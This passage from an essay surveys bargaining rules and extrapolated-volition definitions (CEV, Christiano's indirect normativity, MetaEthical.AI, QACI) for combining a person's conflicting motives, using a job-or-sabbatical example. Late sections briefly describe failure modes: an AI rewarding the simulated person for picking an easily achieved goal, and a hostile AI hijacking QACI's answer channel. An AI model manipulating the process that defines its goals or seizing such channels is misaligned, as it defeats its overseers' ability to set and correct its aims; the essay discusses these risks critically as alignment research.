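An option that nobody would choose can still change the result of the worst-score version. Suppose the person could also leave without notice, which scores (−9, 8) and is worse than ordinary leaving on both motives. The worst scores are now (−9, 2), so the sabbatical has a product of 15 × 3 = 45 and ordinary leaving wins with 10 × 7 = 70. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid this by taking the worst scores only from Pareto-optimal options. The weighted sum has a similar weakness if the AI puts the motives on a common scale by rescaling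 each to run from 0 to 1. Without the extra option, staying and leaving tie at 1, just ahead of the sabbatical at 0.98. Adding it widens the range of security scores, and ordinary leaving then wins easily.

A side that loses little from disagreement has a strong bargaining position. If disagreement means that the person drifts without deciding, the desire for security has an advantage over the desire for adventure, because drifting suits it better. That advantage comes from a habit of postponing decisions rather than from how much the person cares about security, so it seems a poor guide to what they truly prefer. But ignoring what would actually happen without a decision makes the "negotiation" more artificial.

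Nash's rule can also select gambles. If the AI may offer any lottery, a 59% chance of staying and a 41% chance of leaving has a product of 30.7 from (0, 0), slightly more than the sabbatical's 30. The sabbatical wins only if the options are limited to definite plans. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this feature dubious. They imagine a donor who is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and therefore wants to split the money. Nash's rule can justify the split, but it scores a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum just as highly, and they doubt that people who like splitting would be equally happy with the coin toss. Similarly, someone who wants a sabbatical probably doesn't want a 41% chance of resigning.

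In their 2019 draft, they tentatively rank Nash bargaining below a weighted sum with suitably adjusted scales. As Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, the published 2024 version is more even-handed, with neither approach judged clearly better.

### Parliaments and markets in one mind

An older idea is to imagine a parliament in which delegates represent the moral theories. Bostrom (2009) offered this as a metaphor that seemed roughly right but left a lot undetermined. Newberry and Ord fill in some of the rules. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates can trade votes, propose new options and make deals. They believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. The option with the most votes actually wins, so that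 the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters and splits the rest among three theories that object to eating pork, one of which also objects to clams. The diner would order the pork pie if they followed the most likely theory, and linguine with clams if they chose the dish most likely to be permissible (50%). Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, which is few delegates' favourite but which none strongly opposes.

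For a single mind, the delegates would represent motives. If security and adventure have fifty delegates each, the adventure delegates value the sabbatical at 5 but expect 5.5 from the lottery, so they would need a further concession, such as a say in where the person spends the year. Newberry and Ord also note that real delegates would realize over time that their belief about the lottery is false, and stipulate that the imaginary ones don't. That stipulation is hard to reconcile with a simulation meant to reason for longer and better than a person could.

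Majority voting can also go round in circles. Suppose that three equally strong motives rank the options as follows:

| Motive | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Stay | Sabbatical | Leave |
| Rest | Sabbatical | Leave | Stay |
| Dislike of half-measures | Leave | Stay | Sabbatical |

Two of the three motives favor staying over the sabbatical, two favor the sabbatical over leaving, and two favor leaving over staying. If the AI compares the options two at a time by majority vote, the winner depends on which pair it compares first.

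Bundling decisions allows trades between them, but it can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone equally torn between two theories who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. The money matters most under one theory, and the killing matters most under the other. Nash's rule recommends a coin toss for each decision if they are handled separately. If they are bundled, the rule can follow each theory on the decision that matters more under it, so it selects letting the two die and funding extinction prevention. That combination scores 9 under both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence on bundling a serious problem, because any choice of how much to bundle seems arbitrary unless the bundle covers a person's whole life.

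Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person is capable of deciding on now. People can decide about a killing and a donation at once, but not about everything they will ever do. This is a reasonable answer for human beings, but it helps less with simulated deliberation, which removes the limits that keep the plans small. In a simulation, the sub-preferences could bargain over the person's career, marriage, religion and retirement in one package, and the preference for adventure might give up the sabbatical in exchange for something thirty years away.

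Their own theory replaces the parliament with a market. Each moral theory owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it. If the theories don't reach an agreement, each spends its share as it likes, which is the disagreement point. For example, suppose a donor has equal credence in a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If one theory spends its half of the money on a fertility clinic and the other spends its half on a contraception programme, the effects cancel out and both theories score 0. If they agree to spend everything on preventing malaria, each scores 3, and the product of their scores is 9, the highest available.

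Applied to motives, this would give security and adventure each half of the person's time and savings. Its disagreement point is more natural than a coin toss, since people divide their time between things they want. But both motives may need all of the same resource. An employer might let someone take a year off but not work every other week, and then the motives can't each use their half separately. For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues hold a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it. Before the draw, the theories can make contracts about what each will do if it wins.

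### Parts that expect different things

So far the motives have agreed about the facts. If they don't, Harsanyi's fixed weights are no longer right, as Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved for two parties who design a machine to act for both of them. The theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is Pareto-optimal for them exactly when, for some starting weights *w₁* and *w₂*, it always chooses the action that maximises

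*w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[u₂]*

Here *Pᵢ(o)* is the probability that party *i*'s original beliefs gave to the machine's observations so far, given its actions. *Eᵢ[uᵢ]* is the utility party *i* would now expect from the action. The machine therefore uses each party's own beliefs to estimate that party's utility, and shifts weight towards the party whose beliefs better predicted the observations. If the parties have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

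To prove this, Critch imagines a coin, weighted by the parties' weights, that decides at the start whether the first party's beliefs and utilities are the true ones or the second party's are. A policy that is Pareto-optimal for the two parties is also the best policy for someone in this situation, who would use each observation to update their guess about how the coin had landed.

The effect can be very large. Suppose two parts of a mind start with equal weights, and each day one gives rain a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. Every rainy day multiplies the first part's relative weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After ten rainy days in a row, the ratio is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. The second part's wishes count for almost nothing unless far more is at stake for it. With five rainy days and five dry ones, the ratio would instead be about 165 to 1 in the second part's favour.

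Two people might accept this arrangement because it works like a bet. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that a robot will see a cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see green. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and half a cake is worth 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to sharing. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could give them both an expected 27.

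It is less clear why anyone would want their own motives to bet against each other. Alice and Bob agree to their bet, but a motive for adventure has agreed to nothing, and the person may still want adventure just as much after that motive has made ten bad predictions. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar call the theorem a partial but "somewhat cruel" solution, since some values might disappear merely because they came with a worse model of the world. One way to prevent this is to give all the parts the same world model before they bargain, as in their toy model of a person. The weights then stay fixed, but someone still has to decide what goes into the shared model, including how much a gap in a CV matters.

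In one passage, Critch applies the idea to a single mind. He suggests that if a person roughly followed such a policy, the shift of priority might feel to them like finding the answer to a moral question. The person with the job could become convinced that they had never really wanted adventure, when in fact their cautious side had gained priority by forecasting the weather better. Critch also says that Pareto optimality isn't enough for a fair agreement. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights.

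### Unequal gains from more computation

Negotiation adds force to the objection that extra capacity may strengthen some parts more than others. Kulveit and Hadshar suppose that each part has a limited amount of computation, which it can use either to work out what it values or to model the world. Security is the easier of the two motives to evaluate, so it has more computation left for prediction. Under Critch's rule, its better predictions then give it more weight. It gains this weight because it is easy to compute, which is no reason to think that the person cares about it more.

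Markets can have the same bias. Kulveit and Hadshar think markets are probably part of the solution, but that the natural currency for trade between computations is the amount of computation spent. Values that take little computation could then get a larger share, or complex values could be pushed to become simpler. Participants might also collude, which is why working markets have rules and regulators. The market that Kaczmarek and colleagues describe avoids the currency problem because its shares depend on credence, but it also assumes that every theory already has a complete set of scores. Kulveit and Hadshar don't expect social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, to contain a full solution either. The work they know of usually assumes a shared world model and neglects bounded reasoning and changing preferences.

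Nash's rule answers part of the objection, because its result doesn't change when all of one motive's scores grow by the same factor. It doesn't help if extra thought changes the pattern of one motive's scores but not the other's. A designer could allot more thought to harder values, but would need some idea of how much each motive deserves, and no formula in this literature gives that amount.

One reader replied to Kulveit's early work that it would be good news if the mind turned out to be a collection of agents with their own utility functions, because aligning an AI with such a collection is not too hard once there is a reasonable way to divide utility fairly among them. The job example shows how much depends on that condition. But the reply is right about cases where a compromise is nearly as good for each motive as its own favourite, because the method of combining the motives then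 hardly matters. If the sabbatical had scored (8, 7) instead of (6, 5), it would have won under the sum and under Nash's rule from every disagreement point tried above, with or without the doubling. The method matters more when the compromise is mediocre, and a person who has been stuck on a decision for years probably has no better one in view. A longer search might find one, which is a point in favour of simulation that doesn't depend on settling the theory of fair division.

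### Agents made of agents

Kulveit's complaint that there is no good theory of an agent composed of other agents is a little less true than it was. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each part as a probability distribution over outcomes, with a higher probability for outcomes that the part favours. The utility of an outcome *o* to part *i* is the logarithm of its probability, log *Pᵢ(o)*. They chose this measure because it matches the way neural networks learn to predict text. The whole agent combines its parts by logarithmic pooling:

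*P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ*

The weights *βᵢ* add up to 1. The formula is Harsanyi's sum written in the form of Nash's product, because adding weighted logarithms is equivalent to multiplying powers.

A part benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, pooling two parts with different beliefs can never help one without hurting the other. Averaging the distributions also fails, however many outcomes there are, because it amounts to letting a randomly chosen part decide. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every part strictly better off.

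For example, suppose one part gives staying 29.9%, the sabbatical 70% and leaving 0.1%, while the other swaps the figures for staying and leaving. Pooling them with equal weights raises the sabbatical to about 95%, because each part gives almost no weight to the other's alternative. Each part's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53. But a small change can reverse this benefit. If each part instead gives its least favoured option 1% and its other alternative 29%, pooling lowers expected utility from −0.65 to −0.70, and both parts would do better alone. Both parts also favoured the sabbatical before pooling, so they agree more than the parts of the person in the job example do.

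Lee and colleagues also prove that some groups of parts have no set of positive weights that would benefit every member. A simulated deliberation might contain such a group, and then no choice of positive weights would make pooling benefit all of the person's motives. Unequal scaling also remains a problem, since a part whose distribution becomes sharper with more thought will pull the pool towards its favourite outcome. The theory covers a single moment of pooling, with the parts and their weights fixed. Its main application is to language models, and applying it to people means treating what a motive favours as a prediction of what will happen, even though someone can want to leave for ten years and fully expect to stay.

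## Extending the negotiation to a very long deliberation

A designer can work out a negotiation between two or three motives on paper. If the negotiation runs for centuries, the designer has to define it without carrying it out, including what starts it, what the simulated person may do and what ends it. Several authors have written such definitions. Most of these definitions call for simulating the whole person instead of separate motives, and leave any bargaining among the motives to the simulation.

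### Knowing more and thinking faster

The best-known definition begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. In harder cases, an AI would start from a readout or an approximate model of Fred's mind, change it in specified ways, and see what the changed Fred wants.

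The extrapolated Fred knows more, thinks faster and is more the person he wished he were. Thinking faster includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky illustrates the third change with a case in which Fred decides to kill a man named Steve, supposedly to protect other people. The AI finds that Fred actually hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so his volition does not include it.

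Yudkowsky's full proposal combines the volitions of all humanity as they would be if people had "grown up farther together". He did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. He also gives people some control over the procedure. Before determining a person's extrapolated volition, the AI asks which desires that person would want it to take into account, much as a meta-preference can lower the weight of a motive.

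Three measures describe how far the result can be trusted. Yudkowsky called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. The person with the job might end up staying or leaving depending on chance events, or on calculations too large for the AI to do.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. The person might regret leaving if they left and regret staying if they stayed.
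- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance they would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance they would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

Extrapolating the wish to be a better person can increase spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to become affects many later decisions. It can also reduce spread. For example, someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

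Yudkowsky sets no fixed length for the process. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. He also proposes that distant results should count for less, and that positive instructions should lose force faster than warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay, he questions building in such rules from the start, because they might make a poor first design too hard to replace.

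None of the three measures has a formula, so a programmer could not tell how much spread is too much. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar consider coherent extrapolated volition a good list of requirements and ask what it means in terms of training objectives, loss functions and code.

### Christiano's definition

Christiano (2012) tried to make the definition exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that would find the right goals instead of specifying the goals themselves. Christiano offered his version as the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without any caveats would not obviously lead to disaster. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling an AI, but he hoped a precise definition would at least attract precise objections.

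1. **Define the person.** Imagine someone in a box, with a record of everything they perceive and everything they do in response. The mathematical model of that person is the simplest one consistent with the record. Nobody has to find this model, because the record and a definition of "simplest" are enough to pick it out.
2. **Define the environment.** The model receives simulated experiences in a favourable setting, with access to enormous computing power. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the person as spending centuries there reflecting on the nature of the good. They could also use the computing power to improve their own thinking or to build and study AI systems.
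3. **Take the output.** When the person has finished, the process outputs a number, and the real AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The person can set the number equal to the result of any calculation, including one that evaluates the real world with the AI in it. In effect, they write a utility function and the definition applies it.

The first step avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of distinguishing what a person wants from the mistakes they make, because Christiano's model only has to predict what the person would do. Some people worried that a small error in simulating a brain would produce something quite unlike the person. Christiano replied that such an error would also produce bad predictions, which makes the wrong model easier to rule out. His reply holds for situations like the recorded ones, but two models could make the same predictions about every ordinary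 day in the record and still diverge after a century in a setting that no human has experienced.

Leaving the negotiation to the simulated person also avoids having to choose a bargaining rule. Christiano made this point about a committee whose members have not yet found an efficient compromise. The right compromise is hard to infer from the committee's past decisions, but one can ask what its members would agree on after much more discussion. The same could be true of someone whose motives have been deadlocked for ten years. Christiano would let the reflection continue until it had settled enough, which assumes that it does settle.

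*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to requiring the output to be a utility function. A utility function fits consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and the essay suggests that this choice adapts ethics to the technology, since consequentialism may be the easiest ethical theory to teach a computer. The simulated person could write a calculation that gives a low score to any world in which the AI breaks a promise, but they would still have to express the importance of promises as a number.

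### Reasoning about a result nobody can compute

An AI can know something about the result of a calculation without doing the calculation. A chess player can see that the side with an extra queen will probably win without working through every possible game. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Fred, who comes from a remote island and has never heard of paperclips or solar systems, but certainly would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

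Christiano's hope was that if people can reason about what the deliberation would produce, an AI as intelligent as people can do so too. It would have to grasp roughly what the definition is for, and could then learn more by watching people and asking them questions. In *Indirect decision theory*, also by Christiano, the utility of a world *w* is

*U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection*

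and the AI should choose the action *a* that maximises the expected value

*E[U(w) | do(a)]*

where *do(a)* means that the AI takes that action. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this expression, and Christiano argues that people could leave that question to the AI as well.

The expected value covers uncertainty about both the world and what the person would conclude. In an example with invented numbers, an AI thinks the person with the job would reach one of three conclusions after long reflection. Every option has a score under each conclusion.

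| Possible conclusion | Probability | Stay | Sabbatical | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is best | 50% | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Staying is best | 30% | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| The sabbatical is best | 20% | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| **Expected score** | | **3.8** | **7.6** | **5.8** |

The AI would recommend the sabbatical, although that is the least likely of the three conclusions. The calculation needs a common scale, because if the person's scores were three times as high in the case where they favour leaving, leaving would win by 15.8 to 14.6. The definition therefore has to specify how strongly a conclusion counts as well as which option it favours.

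One critic objected that exact predictions of such a deliberation might be impossible, and that it is hard to say what a valid approximate prediction would be without first finding another way to specify goals. Christiano agreed that exact predictions were infeasible, but answered that the AI should maximise expected utility given its uncertainty rather than predict one result and act on it. In the table, maximising expected utility leads to the sabbatical, while acting on one predicted result leads to leaving.

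This tells the AI what to do with its probabilities, but the probabilities could still be badly wrong. Someone can test a prediction about what a person will say next week by waiting a week, but nobody can test centuries of simulated thought that way. Small errors might also add up. If an AI predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and any error ruins everything after it, the chance of getting 100 steps right is about 37%, and for 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. Errors probably do less damage in real deliberation, because a person who misses an argument in one year may find it ten years later. But the AI would need some reason to think this person's deliberation corrects itself. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the AI was often wrong even about choices that closely resembled the ones it had already seen.

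Christiano later revised the definition so that it relied on easier predictions. The present person hands the question to a slightly later version of themselves, who has kept living in the real world under the AI's protection. That person hands it to a later version, and so on, until the last person in the chain says what they want their future to be like. Ideally, the people in the chain would be indistinguishable from real people, so none of them would realise they were hypothetical.

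A reader pointed out that the chain might lead to a future the AI considers very improbable, with unfamiliar features that make people's behaviour there hard to predict. Christiano himself noted that someone late in the chain might realise that an early step was a mistake, but keep quiet because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different future, in which they would not exist.

### MetaEthical.AI and QACI

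June Ku's MetaEthical.AI leaves out the simulated person's life and keeps only their reasoning about values. It assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains of the people in it. The AI looks for a decision algorithm that matches the structure of the causal processes in a person's brain, describes their behaviour compactly and, where possible, interprets them as making sense. It then works out what the terms in that algorithm refer to, starting from sensations and building up to more complex concepts.

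Once it has the algorithm, the AI works out what utility function the algorithm would reach if the person made better decisions about what to value and how to decide, judged by the standards they already use. For example, the person with the job may want their father's approval. That wish is kept if it meets those standards and dropped if it came only from a bias. Ku thinks this is safer than Christiano's approach, which simulates the person's biases along with their reasoning, in strange surroundings that might slowly damage their judgement.

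Ku's approach requires a way to tell reasoning from bias, and one reader asked how anyone could measure a "distortion" of values. Another suspected that people's deepest norms leave most moral questions open, and that their environment and competition for status settle those questions instead. Ku replied that such pressures do cause people's views but are not part of correct reasoning from their norms, so the procedure leaves them out. If the suspicion is right, however, removing these pressures may leave little to extrapolate.

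Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, starts from a real event in which a person receives a question and has a limited period, such as a day, to write an answer. An AI's goal depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been different. One day is not long enough to settle someone's values, but an answer can become the question for another simulated day, so the chain can continue for as long as the person thinks necessary. In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson express this mathematically, and they believe they have filled in most of the critical details.

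| Definition | What starts it | What the simulated person may do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A model of the person's present mind | Learn, think better, and grow in the company of others | Too much spread or muddle |
| Christiano, 2012 | A model fitted to a record of the person | Reflect with enormous computing power | The person gives an output |
| MetaEthical.AI | A complete model of the person's brain | Revise their values by their own standards | Those standards support no further change |
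| QACI | A new question in place of a real one | Anything possible in the interval, including passing on another question | An answer that states a goal |
| Bargaining among sub-preferences | The motives an AI has learned | Bargain, with new facts and arguments | Not specified |

Bargaining among sub-preferences could use any of the other stopping rules, but the rules would not all give the same answer. Yudkowsky would count someone whose motives remain deadlocked after a thousand years as muddled, and the AI would stop without an answer. Christiano's definition would let that person continue until they were ready to give one.

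### When the deliberation goes wrong

Armstrong, whose own method stays close to people's present preferences, argued that the result of such a process cannot serve as a definition of human values, because people can already name ways it might fail. The participants might pressure one another into bad conclusions, or their ideal surroundings might warp them. They might also choose what he calls a siren world, a future that looks wonderful to whoever evaluates it because it was selected for looking wonderful. If we can recognise these as failures, we must be judging them by some standard other than the output of the process. Armstrong wants a theory that makes this standard explicit, so that the definition can include a check for failure.

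A defender of the approach replied that the simulated people can do the checking. They could isolate part of the process, watch it from outside and correct what they find, so they could prevent any problem that people can anticipate today. Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, since one can answer nearly any difficulty by leaving it to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself, and did not trust other people in the simulation to notice them before altering their own minds too much. Including many different people would help find errors but also increase the social pressures.

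The defender then asked why people today would be better placed to solve the problem. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on ourselves better than those on simulated people, and agree with our own values more than with those our simulated successors might have. He would therefore settle questions about values now and leave technical questions until later. Another participant suggested that the simulated people might need only a core set of warnings to start with, and could work out the rest from those. Armstrong broadly agreed, but thought that a theory of human values would directly supply some of those warnings.

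This compromise seems sensible, though it is harder to apply to one person's preferences. Copies of the same person can check each other's arithmetic, but they are likely to miss the same things. One reader of Christiano's proposal also wondered how intelligent the original person would have to be for the process to work.

A more unusual danger is that the real AI might influence the deliberation that defines its goal. A simulated person with enough computing power might predict how the AI would respond to each possible output. Knowing this, the AI could adopt a policy of rewarding the person for choosing an easily achieved goal. The suggested precaution is to give the simulation no input from the AI and to have the person avoid modelling it, at least until they know how to do so safely.

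QACI has a related weakness because it simulates an ordinary day in the real world. A critic imagined that during such a day someone else builds an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. That AI might detect that it was in a simulation, take over the channel that carries the answer and return "make as many paperclips as possible". Leake admitted that this could happen and could only hope that it wouldn't on any of the simulated days. Having a thousand copies of the user check one another would probably not help, because the hostile AI could take over the copies too.

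### Simulated people who might suffer

A detailed enough simulation of a person may itself be a person. If so, simulating a thousand years of someone's deliberation could subject a conscious being to a thousand years of confinement and worry, perhaps many times over if the simulation is repeated to compare different orders of events.

Yudkowsky replies that people already imagine what others would do without creating new people in their heads. An AI might likewise predict general features of a deliberation without simulating it in full. He accepts that a ban on sentient simulations could limit how accurately an AI can predict an individual, but suggests that a whole population might be easier to predict. For example, the AI could be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. This doesn't help with a single person's preferences, because knowing that about 80%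 of people would eventually favour a sabbatical does not establish whether this person would.

Yudkowsky also worried that the ban could bias the results, or prevent the AI from working out what people would conclude about which simulations are sentient. The bargaining proposal simulates motives instead of a whole mind, but those motives must be able to respond to new arguments and imagined futures. The better a simulation does this, the more it resembles the person, so it may not be as safe as a table of weights and scores, which presumably feels nothing.

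In a discussion of QACI, Leake agreed that the AI could save the simulated people and let them live in a good future afterwards. That would avoid killing them when the process ends, but it wouldn't undo any suffering during it. Christiano's approach doesn't require the AI to run the simulation. In his revised version, the AI reasons about the people in the chain very abstractly and cannot predict their individual statements. This makes suffering less likely, but it also means the AI misses whatever depends on the details of a person's thought.

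### What has to work first

Kulveit and Hadshar like the idea of letting people deliberate in a box for thousands of years, but argue that only an already well-aligned AI could reliably arrange this without spoiling it. Christiano's definition reduces this problem, since an AI can pursue the goal without running the deliberation. But developers would still have to build an AI that pursues this goal rather than something that only resembled it in training. As of 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar knew of no proposal that satisfactorily handled people's inner conflicts and was also specific enough to use as a training objective.

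Yudkowsky proposes starting with a version that only has to be good enough to identify a better one. The AI could work out how people would want their wishes extrapolated, then switch to that procedure. As a safety rule, he would trust no part of the system until it had visibly done better than its designers at the same task. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and give a single yes or no. Such a judge might reject a good result, because moral progress can look horrifying in advance. He suggests that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

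By 2026, these authors had produced definitions, but nobody could carry out the deliberations in the form they describe. Ku wrote MetaEthical.AI as a computer program and invited readers to name any function in it that nobody knows how to compute. Running it would still take unlimited computation and complete models of the brains involved. Ku expects a practical version to make a best guess from ordinary data about people. QACI also has a mathematical formalisation, but nobody has fully written out the rules for bargaining among sub-preferences.

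## Whether a better-informed self is an authority on what one wants

Suppose someone wrote out those rules and ran the deliberation, and the result was that the person should leave the job. The person could accept that the calculation was correct and still ask why its result should count as what they want. Philosophers have worked on a version of this question since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. John Rawls and John Harsanyi later gave similar accounts, now known as full-information theories.

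Most of these theories are forms of subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because that person wants them. But people sometimes want things by mistake. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone wants to drink what is in a glass because they believe it is gin, but it is petrol. Subjectivists therefore usually appeal to what the person would want if they knew better. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) defines this view roughly as the claim that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would favour it after some idealization procedure, meaning a specified improvement in their information or reasoning. The "because" means that the informed preference is what makes the thing good. Almost anyone could accept the weaker claim that a better-informed version of a person would be good at spotting what is good for them, as a doctor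 is good at spotting an illness.

### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts vividly to mind, reasons about them correctly and sees which desires survive. Brandt calls this reflection value-free because nobody tells the person what they ought to want. It mainly targets desires and fears that people picked up by association in childhood and then extended too widely. Suppose the person with the job dreads being without a salary because a parent's unemployment once made the family miserable. In therapy they would repeatedly picture how their own case differs, since they have savings and an employer who would hold the post open. If the dread fades, it was irrational in Brandt's sense.

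According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. This objection is hard to answer for stubborn desires, since a compulsion might survive any amount of information and the test would then count it as rational.

In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton keeps the better-informed self but asks what it would want for the actual person, rather than for its own life. Asking what it would want for its own life gives odd results. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, crazy88 (a pseudonym) and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. This person would benefit from looking up the showing times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011)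 describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self's desire to tackle a hard mathematical problem has little to do with a good life for the labourer.

In Railton's version, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The informed self acts as an adviser, so the philosopher Connie Rosati called such accounts ideal-advisor theories. The adviser would want the filmgoer to look up the times, but need not want the labourer to study mathematics. Simulated deliberation needs the same change, because after centuries of reflection the simulated person might have lost all interest in salaries and free Mondays, and its own wishes would then be of little use to someone deciding about next year.

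The repair doesn't specify how the adviser decides what to want for someone else. Shemmer points out that people often want things for others for selfish reasons, as when John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. If an informed self wanted leisure for itself and hard work for the actual person, we would suspect it of malice before concluding that hard work was good for that person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory is meant to define.

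Shemmer suggests a weaker requirement, that the informed self be able in principle to justify its advice to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Suppose the informed self has gone through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. It would like the actual person to convert too, but it could not justify that advice to someone who has no reason to convert. Shemmer thinks this is the only coherent reading of Railton's theory, but that it doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being. Anyone simulating a person's deliberation would face the same choice, since they would have to specify the simulated self's attitude to the real one.

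### Mistakes of fact and choices between values

Carlsmith gives eight cases in which a person's present attitudes seem to be in error.

| Person | Present attitude | After idealization |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his puppy to be happy, but aliens built the "puppy" as a robot without consciousness | Stops caring in this way once he knows |
| Betty | Feels passionately about a cause | Rejects the feeling once she knows it came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in |
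| Cindy | Tries to raise average well-being | Tries to raise total well-being instead, after learning what her theory implies |
| Denny | Is about to spend $10,000 on a piano instead of giving it to a malaria charity | Gives the money away after vividly imagining the lives it would save |
| Ernesto | Is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his hand, which he really doesn't want to do | Wants himself to do it, when he reflects calmly |
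| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays for each swap | Settles on one consistent order |
| Giovanni | Thinks he must ruin a suit to save a drowning child, may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and sees no relevant difference | Decides that there is a difference |
| Harriet | Wants a co-worker to suffer, and wishes she didn't | Loses the desire |

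Only Alfred's case is straightforwardly a mistake of fact. He wants to make a conscious animal happy, and taking a robot to the park doesn't do that. Correcting his belief doesn't change his values. In the other cases, idealization has to favour some of the person's attitudes over others. Betty can learn that she took up her cause to impress a friend, but this doesn't settle whether she should give it up, since many people come to care sincerely about things they started for bad reasons.

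Nearly everyone would side with the calm Ernesto against the frightened one, which makes weakness of will look simpler. But idealization makes Ernesto less emotional and Denny more so, so no general rule about emotion covers both. Harriet's case depends on a meta-preference, her wish not to have the desire. Carlsmith asks why that wish should take priority, given that both are just desires, one of which is about the other. Armstrong's method gives each meta-preference a limited weight, so the wish doesn't automatically take priority, but the outcome then depends on how large that weight is.

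More information doesn't remove the need for such choices. Subjectivists usually follow David Hume in thinking that facts can show people how to get what they want but not what to want for its own sake. Carlsmith argues that if this is true of the few facts a person knows now, it's also true of all the facts. Someone who knew everything would still have to settle most of the conflicts in the table.

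A being with its goals written in one place would not have this problem. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot for its utility function. Someone could make Clippy smarter and better informed, then check that it still wanted paperclips. But they could also learn what Clippy values by reading the slot, so Clippy needs idealization only to find better ways of making paperclips. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are hard to separate. A designer improving a person's reasoning therefore has no separate set of values to hold fixed or to check the result against. The AI in the proposal would in effect create the missing slot, as a set of weights and scores, but the job example showed that these depend heavily on the wording of questions and the choice of scale.

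### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that people have good reason to keep a watch charged and clean because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and there would be no point in improving it. Subjectivists say that a person's desires make things good, so Enoch asks why they don't simply accept the desires people actually have.

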